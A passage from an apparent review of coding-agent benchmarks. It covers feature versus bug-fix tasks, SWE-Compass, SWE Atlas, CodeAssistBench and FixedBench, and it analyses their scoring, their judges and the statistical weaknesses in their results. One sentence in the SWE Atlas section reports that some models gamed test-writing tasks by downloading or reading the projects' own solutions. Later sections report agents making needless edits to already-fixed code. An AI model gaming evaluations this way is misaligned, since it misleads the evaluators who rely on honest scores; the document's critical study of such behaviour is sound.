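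Restoring deleted code also differs from ordinary feature work because the feature has already been designed and the surrounding project was built to accommodate it. Zhou and colleagues blocked access to the original projects during the runs, but the original code is public, so a model may have been trained on it. They found little relation between a task's age and its pass rate, which is some evidence against memorisation.

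### Harder, or just larger?

All these comparisons between features and bugs have the same weakness. The feature tasks need much more code.

| Benchmark | Average lines changed | Average files changed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 14 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench | 38 | 1.7 |
| FEA-Bench | 129 | 2.6 |
| NoCode-bench, verified set | 179 | 2.4 |
| FeatureBench, tasks in existing projects | 790 | 15.7 |

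Some of this comes from the nature of features, but some comes from how the tasks were selected. Zhou and colleagues accepted only tasks with more than 100 lines to write, so FeatureBench has no small features, while Verified's screening removed most of the long bug fixes. Comparing 74% on Verified with 11% on FeatureBench therefore means comparing small repairs with large features, and pass rates on FeatureBench fall as the amount of code rises. A fair test would give the same agent bug fixes and features of similar length from the same projects, which none of these teams did.

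If features made up 43% of Verified's tasks, as in Pro, instead of 14%, the gaps of 9 to 17 points that Kim and colleagues found would lower an overall score by 3 to 5 points. NoCode-bench implies a larger effect. If Qwen3-Coder resolved Verified's features at its NoCode-bench rate of 38%, it must have resolved about 75% of the other tasks to reach 69.6% overall, and the new mix would lower its score by 11 points. This estimate is probably too high, since NoCode-bench's features are larger than most of those in Verified. On either estimate, the shortage of features raises scores on Verified, but by much less than the difference between the headline scores of the two kinds of benchmark.

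### Spread, novelty and centrality

Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, wanted to know which feature benchmark to use and found that the available ones differed too much for the word "feature" to be a guide. They set the labels aside and measured the reference solutions in 2,487 tasks: 500 from Verified, 230 from SWE-Gym Lite (another set of Python issues), 1,401 from FEA-Bench, 156 from FeatBench and 200 from FeatureBench. They describe each solution in three ways:

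- **Spread** is how widely the change reaches across the project's files and folders.
- **Novelty** is the share of changed lines that are additions.
- **Centrality** is how connected, how busy and how complex the affected code is.

As an example of the calculation, a hypothetical patch to a project with 40 folders adds 70 lines and deletes 20 in `src/api/users.py`, and adds 10 lines in `src/db/store.py`.

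For spread, the main measure is the radius, the share of the project's folders that lie on the path to a changed file. The patch touches files under `src`, `src/api` and `src/db`, so its radius is 3/40, or 0.075. A second measure, entropy, describes how evenly the changes are divided between files. With 90% of the changed lines in one file and 10% in the other, it is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

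An even split across files gives an entropy of 1, and a one-file patch gets 0. For patches with more than two files, Shayanfar and colleagues divide by log₂ of the number of files to keep the maximum at 1. They leave entropy out of the overall comparison because so many SWE-bench and SWE-Gym patches change only one file.

Novelty is a simpler measure, the share of changed lines that are additions. The patch adds 80 lines and deletes 20, so it scores 80/(80 + 20) = 0.8. The score doesn't depend on what the lines do, so an added line of comment counts as much as an added line of a new algorithm.

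Centrality combines four shares:

| Measure | Invented patch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the changed modules by others | 12 of the project's 400 | 0.03 |
| Imports that the changed modules make | 8 of 400 | 0.02 |
| Commits in the past 180 days that touched the changed files | 30 of 200 | 0.15 |
| Size and complexity of the changed functions | 1% of the project's total | 0.01 |

The centrality score is the average base-10 logarithm of these shares, about −1.5 here. A patch to a little-used part of the project would score lower.

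A statistical procedure then sorted the five benchmarks into groups on each scale. It found four groups each time, so exactly one pair shared a group. No pair did so twice, so every pair differs on at least two of the three scales. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differ on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes. On novelty, FeatBench shared a group with SWE-Gym Lite, so by this measure it is more like a set of bug fixes than like the other two feature benchmarks.

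Two benchmarks in different groups may still contain many similar tasks, because the procedure could separate benchmarks whose averages were only 0.2 standard deviations apart. Two bell curves at that distance overlap by 92%.

Some of the differences come from how the builders made the tasks. FeatureBench's novelty scores are close to 1 because its reference solutions mostly restore deleted code. FEA-Bench has the lowest centrality of the three feature benchmarks, probably because new functions have little history and not much other code depends on them yet.

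### What makes a run succeed

Shayanfar and colleagues ran three Claude models in Claude Code and three Qwen 3.5 models in Qwen Code on all 2,487 tasks between April and June 2026, a total of 14,922 runs. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, resolved 1,083 tasks, or 44%. The researchers don't give a separate rate for each benchmark.

For all six models, successful runs were more concentrated among tasks with low spread and low centrality, though the associations were modest (0.14 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect association). Successes were relatively common at both ends of the novelty scale, while failures were more common in the middle, where a solution combines additions with deletions. Adding code may therefore be easier for models than changing how existing code behaves, which would make FeatBench's kind of feature a useful test.

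That reading needs caution because the analysis pools all five benchmarks. More than half the tasks come from FEA-Bench, and a benchmark whose tasks are hard for some other reason could create a pattern by itself. For example, if FeatureBench's solutions have a high spread but agents fail most of its tasks because the tests are strict, spread will look like the cause. Shayanfar and colleagues didn't adjust for differences between benchmarks, and they say their results don't establish causes.

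The same problem affects their finding about hints. When Opus 4.6 resolved a task, its patch tended to be larger than the developers' on FeatBench, which gives no implementation hints, and about the same size on FEA-Bench, which provides signatures. Perhaps signatures keep an agent from building more than it needs. But the two benchmarks also differ in their projects, kinds of task and selection rules, and nobody in this study ran the same tasks with and without signatures.

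On FeatureBench, Opus's passing patches were smaller than the originals. Comments and descriptions make up a third of the original lines, and an agent can pass the tests without restoring them. But leaving them out doesn't explain why Opus also changed fewer files and functions. It may have found more compact solutions, or it may have left out something the tests don't check.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of hints directly by removing the signatures and import paths from their 30-task subset. Gemini 3 Pro then solved one task instead of three, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved five instead of six. The researchers call this a marked decline, but a difference of three tasks across two models could easily be chance.

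Even without a measured effect, the hints change which situations a score applies to. FEA-Bench and FeatureBench reasonably imitate a developer who already knows which functions a feature needs and gives the agent their signatures. Someone who can only describe what the software should do leaves the agent to choose the names, structure and location of the new code. FeatBench withholds such hints, but its features never need a new function.

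## SWE-Compass: eight kinds of work in one benchmark

Researchers mostly had to use separate benchmarks to compare feature work with bug fixes. SWE-Compass, which Xu and colleagues at the video company Kuaishou and Nanjing University published in November 2025, includes eight kinds of work and runs the same agents on all of them. It has 2,000 tasks from 40 projects in ten programming languages. The leading model's average score on bug fixes barely changes when feature tasks are included, but adding code questions and broken-installation tasks raises it by several points, partly because of how the benchmark scores them.

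### Eight types from developers' discussions

Xu and colleagues collected discussions about software projects from GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model sorted the discussions by type of task, starting with four common topics as labels. A program then grouped similar labels, and a model added, changed or deleted some before the next round. After five rounds, the list had settled at eight types.

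| Task type | Starting material | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | A pull request that resolves an error or a failing test | Share of tasks whose tests pass |
| New feature | A pull request that adds a new module or function | The same |
| Enhancement | A pull request that extends something existing | The same |
| Refactoring | A pull request that restructures code without changing what it does | The same |
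| Performance | A pull request that improves running speed by more than 30% | Share of tasks where the code passes its test in under 80% of the original time |
| Test generation | A pull request with more than five new test functions | Share of code lines that the agent's tests run |
| Configuration and deployment | A working installation recipe, deliberately broken | No rule given |
| Code understanding | Questions that GPT-5 wrote about a pull request | Share of checklist points that an AI judge accepts |

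The discussions determined which types to include, but not how many tasks each should have. The list also has no obvious place for MULocBench's usage questions. Someone who wants to call SponsorBlock from a Python script needs to know how to use the software, while the code-understanding tasks are about how a piece of code works. Stack Overflow has many usage questions, so they are probably missing partly because of the initial labels or the model that did the sorting.

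### Most of the environments would not build

SWE-Compass keeps several of SWE-bench's selection rules. Projects needed at least 500 stars, more than 1,000 issues and pull requests, recent activity and working unit tests. Pull requests had to be merged, linked to a descriptive issue and accompanied by tests. About 50,000 pull requests qualified.

For each one, a script used files such as `requirements.txt` to write a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container that packages a program with everything it needs to run. The builders then ran the project's tests before and after applying the gold patch. Only about 2% of the environments worked, or roughly 1,000. Thirty experts read the error logs, added missing packages, resolved version conflicts, and tried again, which raised the share to 8%, or about 4,000. The final 2,000 tasks come from these working environments.

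SWE-bench lost about 80% of its candidates at the equivalent stages, using environments its builders prepared by hand for 12 Python projects. A 92% loss across ten languages leaves more room for bias. Projects with simple builds were more likely to get through, and the kinds of work common in those projects may have been too. Xu and colleagues don't report survival rates by task type, so the size of this effect is unknown.

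SWE-Compass also filtered the candidates by difficulty, using the number of files and lines changed and the results of trial runs by several models, to keep tasks of moderate complexity. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate good models from bad ones. But if most new features are harder than most bug fixes, keeping only the moderately complex examples of each will hide some of that difference in difficulty.

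### Filtering, breaking and asking

Five of the types come from real pull requests, which the builders sorted with rules and, for some types, with GPT-5. For performance, they looked for changes that made the code faster, where the code passed the same tests before and after. These tasks don't need a test that goes from failing to passing, as SWE-bench requires, because the improvement is measured by running time. If the original code takes ten seconds, the agent's version has to pass the tests and finish in under eight.

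The refactoring results are harder to explain. If every test passed before the change, an agent that did nothing would pass too. But most agents failed most of these tasks, so some of the tests must fail at the start, perhaps because they call a function by the name the developers gave it during the refactoring. In that case, agents have to guess names, a problem the feature benchmarks also had to solve.

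For configuration tasks, the builders started with a working Dockerfile, removed or replaced packages at random, and kept the result if the build failed or a previously passing test failed. The agent has to repair the broken configuration. The builders used a similar method for test generation. They started with a pull request that had a full set of tests, kept cases where the test suite was incomplete, and asked the agent to write tests for the code change.

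Code-understanding tasks needed the most invention. GPT-5 read an issue, its gold patch and its tests, and wrote questions such as which functionality the change affects. After a filter removed the easy and ambiguous questions, GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each remaining one, listing the points a good answer should contain. A language model judges each answer against its checklist. An answer that meets three of five points scores 60%, but one that contains only code scores zero, because the judge's instructions require an explanation in English.

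### Scores by type

Xu and colleagues ran ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, in the SWE-Agent scaffold without internet access. The table lists the five with the highest overall scores, ordered by success on bugs.

| Task type | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 24.5 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| New features | 16.5 | 17.9 | 14.2 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
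| Enhancements | 32.1 | 25.4 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 21.0 |
| Refactoring | 28.2 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| Performance | 32.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 28.9 | 26.4 |
| Test generation | 25.0 | 23.4 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Configuration | 51.0 | 49.5 | 39.0 | 40.5 | 42.5 |
| Code understanding | 56.8 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 48.2 |

All ten models did better on enhancements than on new features or bugs. The same was true of the five models that the researchers also ran in Claude Code. "Feature request" therefore covers two kinds of work with quite different success rates. Claude succeeded on about 32% of enhancements and 17% of new features. The higher rate on enhancements seems to conflict with Shayanfar and colleagues' finding that failures are relatively common among tasks that mix additions with deletions, as many enhancements do. Perhaps the new features need more code, but Xu and colleagues don't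 give patch sizes by type.

Five of the ten models did better on bug fixes and five did better on new features, so there is no consistent gap between the two. In contrast, all seven models that Kim and colleagues tested did worse on features. One likely reason for the difference is that the bugs in SWE-Compass are hard. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved about 70% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but 24.5% of the bug fixes in SWE-Compass. The scaffolds differ, but the tasks do too. Reference solutions change an average of 4.7 files in SWE-Compass and 1.3 in Verified, by the SWE-Compass researchers' count. Both collections consist largely or entirely of bug fixes, yet the difference of about 46 points between them is bigger than the difference between any two types of task within SWE-Compass.

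Programming language matters almost as much as task type. Claude scored 52.7% on Java tasks and 17.2% on TypeScript. If the configuration tasks included more Java than the feature tasks, some of the apparent effect of task type would be due to language. The published scores list task types and languages separately, so readers can't use them to check this.

### What happens when the weights change

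Suppose that a team spends half its time on bugs, a quarter on new features and a quarter on enhancements. Claude's expected score is

0.5 × 24.5 + 0.25 × 16.5 + 0.25 × 32.1 = 24.4%

The agent's score on bugs alone is 24.5%. Its low score on new features and high score on enhancements offset each other, so a benchmark of only these bugs would have predicted the team's average almost perfectly, but not the agent's difficulty with new modules.

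| Task mix | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs only | 24.5 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Half bugs, a quarter new features, a quarter enhancements | 24.4 | 21.0 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 15.0 |
| All eight types equally | 33.4 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| Average printed by Xu and colleagues | 31.8 | 27.2 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 22.7 |

Weighting all eight types of work equally gives Claude a score nine points higher than its score on bug fixing alone. Configuration and code understanding account for about seven of those points, since the other six types average 26.5%. On these figures, a bug-only benchmark understates performance on a broader mix, but the strength of that conclusion depends on whether the two high-scoring types can be compared with the rest.

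The printed average of 31.8% is probably an average across tasks. The caption describes it as the average across task types, but that would be 33.4%. Every score for configuration tasks is a multiple of half a point, as it would be with 200 tasks, and the decimals in the scores for four other types suggest 174 to 224 tasks each. If bug fixing has about 570 tasks and the two remaining types have about 210 each, a per-task average comes within about 0.1 points of the printed figure in all but one of the 15 runs. SWE-Compass would then contain at least two and a half times as many bug fixes as tasks of any other type, although its builders aimed for a balanced sample.

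No set of weights suits everyone. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examines 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains' programming tools. The engineers' requests included questions, planning, review and refactoring, often within one session. Three public collections of agent sessions had markedly different mixes. The paper recommends that benchmark designers name a target group of users and measure that group's work.

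### Which model comes out ahead

The models' ranking changes with the kind of work. Qwen3-Coder-480B beats Claude on new features, and Kimi K2 ranks fifth on bugs but third overall.

Neither Qwen's lead on new features nor Kimi's rise to third place is solid, because the margins are very small. Qwen leads on new features by 1.4 points, or about three tasks, and in Claude Code it falls behind Claude, 11.8% to 21.2%. On bugs, Kimi is less than a point, or about five tasks, behind both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its overall lead over Gemini is 0.3 points. Kimi also places third on bugs and features combined, so its rise doesn't depend on the AI judge or the broken Dockerfiles.

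DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose Qwen model, provide a stronger case. In the SWE-Agent scaffold, DeepSeek scored lower than Qwen on bugs (7.7% versus 12.2%) but higher on configuration (40% versus 23%). With hundreds of tasks, gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. But in the Claude Code scaffold, DeepSeek's configuration score fell to 19% and Qwen's was 21%, so the ranking did not reverse.

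First place depends less on the mix of work. Claude led on seven of the eight types in SWE-Agent, so few mixes would put another model first. If the work were only bug fixes and new features, Qwen3-Coder-480B would overtake Claude once new features made up more than three-quarters of it.

### Percentages of different things

Claude's score of 24.5% on bugs means it fully resolved about a quarter of the tasks. Its 56.8% on code understanding means the judge accepted that share of the checklist points in an average answer, so Claude may have given complete answers much less often. For example, if each answer had five points and Claude had an independent 56.8% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all five about 6% of the time.

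*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by scoring every task as a pass or a fail. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 124 questions about code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactorings, all written by software engineers. For one question, the agent has to explain why replies in SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes reach the wrong user, and run the software to show the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 67% of the grading checklist, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 33%, and GPT-5.4 demonstrated the fault convincingly but left out one required scenario. All three failed, whereas SWE-Compass would have given them partial credit.

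Line coverage records which lines a test runs, not whether the test would fail if those lines were wrong. In a task from paperless-ngx, a document management program, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for the function that processes incoming mail, but chose a case where the function should do nothing. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the whole function with `return 0`, the test still passed, yet it would have earned line coverage. Coverage also has no natural pass mark, so Claude's 25% on test generation is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the code the developers' own tests run.

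Equal weights don't give the types equal influence on the overall average, either. Across the ten models run in SWE-Agent, scores range from 9.4% to 17.9% on new features and from 17.9% to 56.8% on code understanding. The second range is more than four times as wide, so code understanding separates the models' averages far more than new features do. For readers who care about new features, that column is a better guide than the average.

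Configuration probably has an objective test, such as whether the repaired Dockerfile builds, but the tasks are artificial. When someone deletes a package from a working Dockerfile, the error message will often name it, and the agent can rely on a small repair existing. Real failures can come from two packages that need incompatible versions of a third, or from wrong settings like those that stopped Fooocus from loading its model. The benchmark builders' script had already produced some 49,000 Dockerfiles that didn't work, and experts had repaired about 3,000 of them. Those 3,000 real failures would arguably have made better tasks than the deliberately broken Dockerfiles, even though a program had written the originals.

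Excluding configuration and code understanding because of these doubts leaves six types, on which Claude scores 26.5%. If performance and test generation are also excluded, it scores 25.3% on the remaining four, which all depend on tests. Either way, Claude's score on the broader mix is within two percentage points of its score on bugs alone.

### Why the agents failed

Xu and colleagues took 600 failed SWE-Agent runs from each of three models and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose one main reason for each failure. In 30% to 34% of the runs, depending on the model, the agent had misunderstood the requirement, a category that includes looking in the wrong files. In 29% to 42%, it had produced an incomplete solution or damaged something else. Gaps in technical knowledge accounted for only 5% to 8%.

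The models failed in somewhat different ways. Qwen3-Coder-480B had the highest share of failures from incomplete or damaging solutions, at 42%, compared with 33% for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop in 8.3% of its failures. The judge attributed 20.8% of Claude's failures to inadequate testing.

These shares are only a rough guide. The categories overlap, since failing to find the root cause of a bug counts as a misunderstanding, while treating only its symptoms counts as an incomplete solution. The judge's instructions called for the problem and a record of the run, but not the gold patch or the failed test, so it often had to infer what had gone wrong. "Inadequate testing" is also a strange reason for a bug fix to fail, because better testing would have revealed the mistake but wouldn't have prevented it by itself. The shares also cover all task types together, so they don't explain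 why agents do worse on new features than on enhancements.

### Results with 2026 models

The SWE-Compass scores are now old. The ICML 2026 version of the paper still reports Xu and colleagues' original count of ten models in two scaffolds. *KAT Coder V2.5 Dev*, the model card for a 2026 model from the same company, gives test settings for seven benchmarks, but SWE-Compass isn't one of them.

SWE Atlas reports newer scores on three of the eight types of work. Raghavendra and colleagues ran each of these models three times in its developer's own scaffold.

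| Model | Code questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 32.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.2% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% |

Code understanding was the highest-scoring type for four of the five models in the SWE-Compass table, but here it's the lowest for five of six. The questions here are harder because many of them require the agent to run the program, and an answer that misses one point fails. Code understanding therefore scored high in SWE-Compass, and raised the average there, at least partly because of that benchmark's questions and scoring.

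The order of the models again depends on the type of work. GPT-5.4 leads on test writing and Claude Opus 4.7 on refactoring, though Opus's four-point lead there amounts to only three of the 70 tasks. The difference is clearer for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 15 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on code questions but slightly ahead of it on refactoring. Someone choosing between those two for help understanding an unfamiliar project would learn little from their refactoring scores.

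Refactoring scores also depend heavily on what counts as success. When Raghavendra and colleagues compared models in a common scaffold, every model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the refactorings. Scores were far lower when a language model also checked whether the agent had restructured the code as asked and removed what was no longer needed. In a task from k6, a load-testing tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the requested method but left the two old ones beside it, and it also failed a test. SWE-Compass judges refactoring by tests alone, so an agent could get credit despite leaving unneeded code behind.

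Smaller studies also divide their results by type of work. In *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on numerical computing software, Codex 5.4 solved four of five refactorings but 38% of the features. The newer Codex 5.5 solved three of the five refactorings and 59% of the features. Five refactorings are too few to rank the two models on that type of work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares how well agents build on code written by another agent and code written by a human. Building on agent-written code lowered success by an average of 8.2 points for refactoring and 4.1 for bug fixes. A benchmark made of bug fixes in human-written projects would not show that difference.

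Benchmark designers are still broadening the mix of tasks. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) has 80 code tasks, of which only 10 are bug fixes. Its requests come from five simulated roles, including product managers and operations staff.

Scores on the newer benchmarks have kept rising. Raghavendra and colleagues ran successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.1 in August 2025 to 4.7 in April 2026, and each did better than the last on all three types of task. GPT-5.5 scores 45.4% on code questions on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard. Scale Labs had to revise the test-writing tasks after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began to look up the projects' own solutions, by downloading them or reading them from installed packages.

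## CodeAssistBench: user questions and mistakes as test tasks

Amazon's CodeAssistBench uses questions that people file in a project's own issue tracker, which often end with an explanation, a corrected command or a change to the user's own file. SWE-Compass and SWE Atlas include questions about code, but not these. The best of six models from early 2025 or before fully answered 29% of a sample from popular projects and 16% of a sample from new ones. If every task in a benchmark needs a patch, the benchmark also can't test whether an agent recognises an issue that needs none.

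### A mistake in the user's own file

In Ansible issue 78759, which Zhang and colleagues include in MULocBench, a user's loop failed with `{{sysctl.values}}` but worked with `{{sysctl['values']}}`. Ansible evaluates these expressions with the template language Jinja, in which a dot looks for a built-in attribute before a dictionary entry, while square brackets look for the entry first. Every Python dictionary has a built-in method called `values`, so the loop probably received that method instead of the user's list.

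The fix changes nothing in Ansible, so no reliable test can go from failing to passing. A test that expects dot notation to return the method passes before and after the fix, and a test that expects the user's list fails both times.

An agent that had to produce a patch could still make the user's file work by changing Ansible so that dot notation looks up a dictionary's entries before its methods. That change could break other people's files wherever they call a method on a dictionary that has an entry with the same name.

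Benchmark builders could instead put the user's file into the task and test whether the corrected loop runs. This works if the user has posted enough of the file. It doesn't help with the SponsorBlock question, where the user has no faulty file.

### From a closed question to a test conversation

*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) started with 25,656 issues labeled "question" or "help wanted". They come from two groups of projects in seven programming languages: the most-starred projects of any age, and projects created after November 2024, which were unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

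A script dropped conversations with only one participant and any that contained links, images or video. A language model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each remaining issue, including whether someone other than the author had solved it, whether the author had confirmed this, and whether the solution would still work in April 2025. These filters left 3,342 issues, or 13% of the starting pool. They favour questions with a confirmed answer from someone else, since they exclude issues whose author gave up or found the answer alone.

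Many of the remaining issues are closer to troubleshooting than to asking how a program works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the issues behind 310 of the models' answers. Logic errors and environment problems each made up nearly 30%, though some of the logic errors may be real bugs. The benchmark therefore overlaps with MULocBench's user-induced problems (29% of that dataset) as well as its usage questions.

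For 294 issues, the answer depended on a particular software environment. Claude wrote five candidate Dockerfiles for each and tried to repair them if all five failed. It succeeded for 238 issues, and the benchmark's builders discarded the other 56, which left 3,286 issues from 214 projects. C++ lost the most, with only 28 of its 53 environments building. In the final benchmark, 93% of issues have no build that could be used to check an answer.

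Each issue has a short list of satisfaction conditions instead of tests. Claude extracted these conditions from the original conversation. A condition describes what the user needs without specifying how to provide it. For example, "vectorized conditional selection" is acceptable, but "use `numpy.where`" is too specific.

Three language models then take part in each test:

1. The simulated user asks the original question. It knows the satisfaction conditions and sees similar exchanges from other issues, which guide its replies.
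2. The model under test plays the maintainer. It can read the project's files and run commands where an environment exists.
3. The conversation continues until the simulated user is satisfied or ten turns have passed. A judge then marks the help as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and separately rates its length.

In one issue, a user wanted to change the network ports of an application and its Cloudflare proxy to avoid a conflict with other programs. GPT-4.1 mini's answer met all three conditions: it explained how to change the application's port, pointed out that the proxy's port didn't need to be exposed, and supplied a working settings file. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer was incomplete. A "correct" verdict requires every condition, whereas SWE-Compass's code-understanding scores give partial credit.

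Real users may behave differently from the simulated one, since they misreport what they tried, change their minds, or leave. *SWE-Together* (2026), a later benchmark of interactive sessions, classifies CodeAssistBench as having real tasks but no real user sessions.

### Scores on old and new projects

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested six models on 544 issues: 350 from the popular projects and 194 from the recent ones.

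| Model | Recent: correct | Recent: partially correct | Popular: correct | Popular: partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.5% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 13.4% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11.3% | 33.5% | 27.1% | 40.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.3% | 30.9% | 25.7% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.3% | 25.9% | 13.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.2% | 30.9% | 16.9% | 43.4% |

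These averages depend on an artificial mix of tasks, because the researchers chose similar numbers of issues for each language and each conversation length, as far as supply allowed. Long conversations are probably harder, so the scores may be lower than they would be on all 3,286 issues.

Every model did worse on the recent projects. The researchers attribute this mainly to libraries and language features that appeared after the models' training. To test this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rebuild 50 of the recent issues in small artificial projects that used older library versions. It then answered 74% of these correctly, compared with 11% on the real recent projects.

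That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar libraries. The artificial projects were also smaller and better documented, and the model that answered the questions had written their code. Claude should have known many of the popular projects' libraries, but it scored only 26% on those projects, 48 points below its 74% on the artificial ones. The gap between the popular and recent projects was 14 points. Size, documentation and familiar code probably explain much of the 74%. The popular projects' answers are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

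The scores are too old to describe current models. Later papers have used the benchmark mainly to test improvements to agents. *CODESTRUCT* (2026), for example, reports that tools for reading and editing code by its syntactic structure raised GPT models' accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 4.4. *ReConMem* (2026), which tests a memory system for long conversations, uses a smaller set of 274 issues called CAB Verified.

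### How far to trust the judge

Two software engineers independently graded 310 answers using the judge's instructions. They agreed with each other on the overall verdict 75% of the time. The judge's verdict matched one engineer's 66% of the time and the other's 56%, for an average of 61%. Kim, Garg and colleagues report an average of 66%, but that figure also counts agreement on whether an answer was too long, which is easier to assess.

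People also disagree about these answers, so perfect agreement isn't a reasonable target. But the judge adds considerable error of its own, and the agreement rates don't show whether it is too strict or too lenient. GPT-4.1 mini's three-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on the recent projects amounts to six issues, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

The satisfaction conditions can also be wrong. Reviewers judged 86% of the conditions accurate across 70 issues, and in about a third of the reviews they wanted to add one. A good answer can fail because a condition is inaccurate, or an incomplete answer can pass because a condition is missing. Issues have about three conditions each, so if errors were independent, more than a third of the issues would have at least one inaccurate condition.

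*UserSWE* (2026), another conversational benchmark, tries to tie the judge's verdicts more closely to test results. Its developers warn that unrestricted judges infer more than the results show, so they run tests after every turn, have one model write a verdict from the results, and require a model from another family to approve it. The second model could also check answers to plain questions, but nothing replaces the tests when the right response changes no code.

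### When the right patch is empty

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FixedBench from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, applying the gold patch to each before the agent started. The agent received the original bug report, although the bug was gone. It could add tests or documentation, but any change to the program's code counted as a failure.

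The agents tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, mostly in their developers' own scaffolds. They changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the program and its latest commit had already fixed the issue.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models left the repaired code unchanged and how often they resolved the same issues in the original code.

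| Instruction added to the issue | Sonnet 4.6: left repaired code alone | Sonnet 4.6: resolved original issue | GPT-5.4 mini: left repaired code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: resolved original issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the problem; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

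When told to reproduce the bug, Sonnet recognised in about 80% of runs that it was already fixed, but left the code alone in only 66%. It did better when the instructions made clear that changing nothing was acceptable.

Adding already-fixed issues to a benchmark might barely change its overall score. If they made up a fifth of the tasks, Sonnet's score without extra instructions would fall from 72.0% to 70.6%, even though it would make needless edits in 7% of all tasks. Rankings could change more. With the last instruction in the table, Sonnet leads by 7 points on the original issues and GPT-5.4 mini leads by 8 on the already-fixed ones, so GPT-5.4 mini would move ahead once already-fixed issues made up about 47% of the tasks. Both leads are small for a sample of 200.

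Cautious agents can also leave broken code unfixed. In 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch from a weaker model instead of the correct one. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 71% of these tasks, and in 81% with the last instruction. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77% and 94%. Without extra instructions, both models left faulty patches alone more often than correct ones. The two sets of tasks differ, but this result gives little reason to think the agents were distinguishing working code from broken code.

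FixedBench counts all needless edits, including harmless ones. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined extra edits in patches from 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, where some change was necessary. Of the unneeded pieces of code that the researchers could probe, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on similar inputs. A maintainer would have to check such changes, though they aren't always faults.

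### Vague reports and invalid ones

*Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) presents BouncerBench, which tests whether models hold back for a different reason, when an issue is too vague. It uses the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI's annotators had screened, including 650 with vague issues that models should reject. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 27% of the vague issues, GPT-4.1 13% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4%. They also rejected between 0.6% and 5.4% of the clear issues. All the issues, vague and clear, eventually led to a merged fix, so BouncerBench doesn't test whether a model can recognise a report like the Ansible one.

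Instead of guessing at a vague issue or rejecting it, a model can ask the user for the missing details. Vijayvargiya et al. (2026), in *Ambig-SWE*, found that asking improved models' results by up to 74%, although the models had trouble telling vague requests from clear ones.

*IssueLighter* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Ansible case. Of 520 recent reports from the Python projects pandas, scikit-learn and mypy, maintainers had rejected the central claim or request in 257 (49%). The sample excludes duplicates and reports by maintainers, so 49% is not the share for all reports in the projects' trackers.

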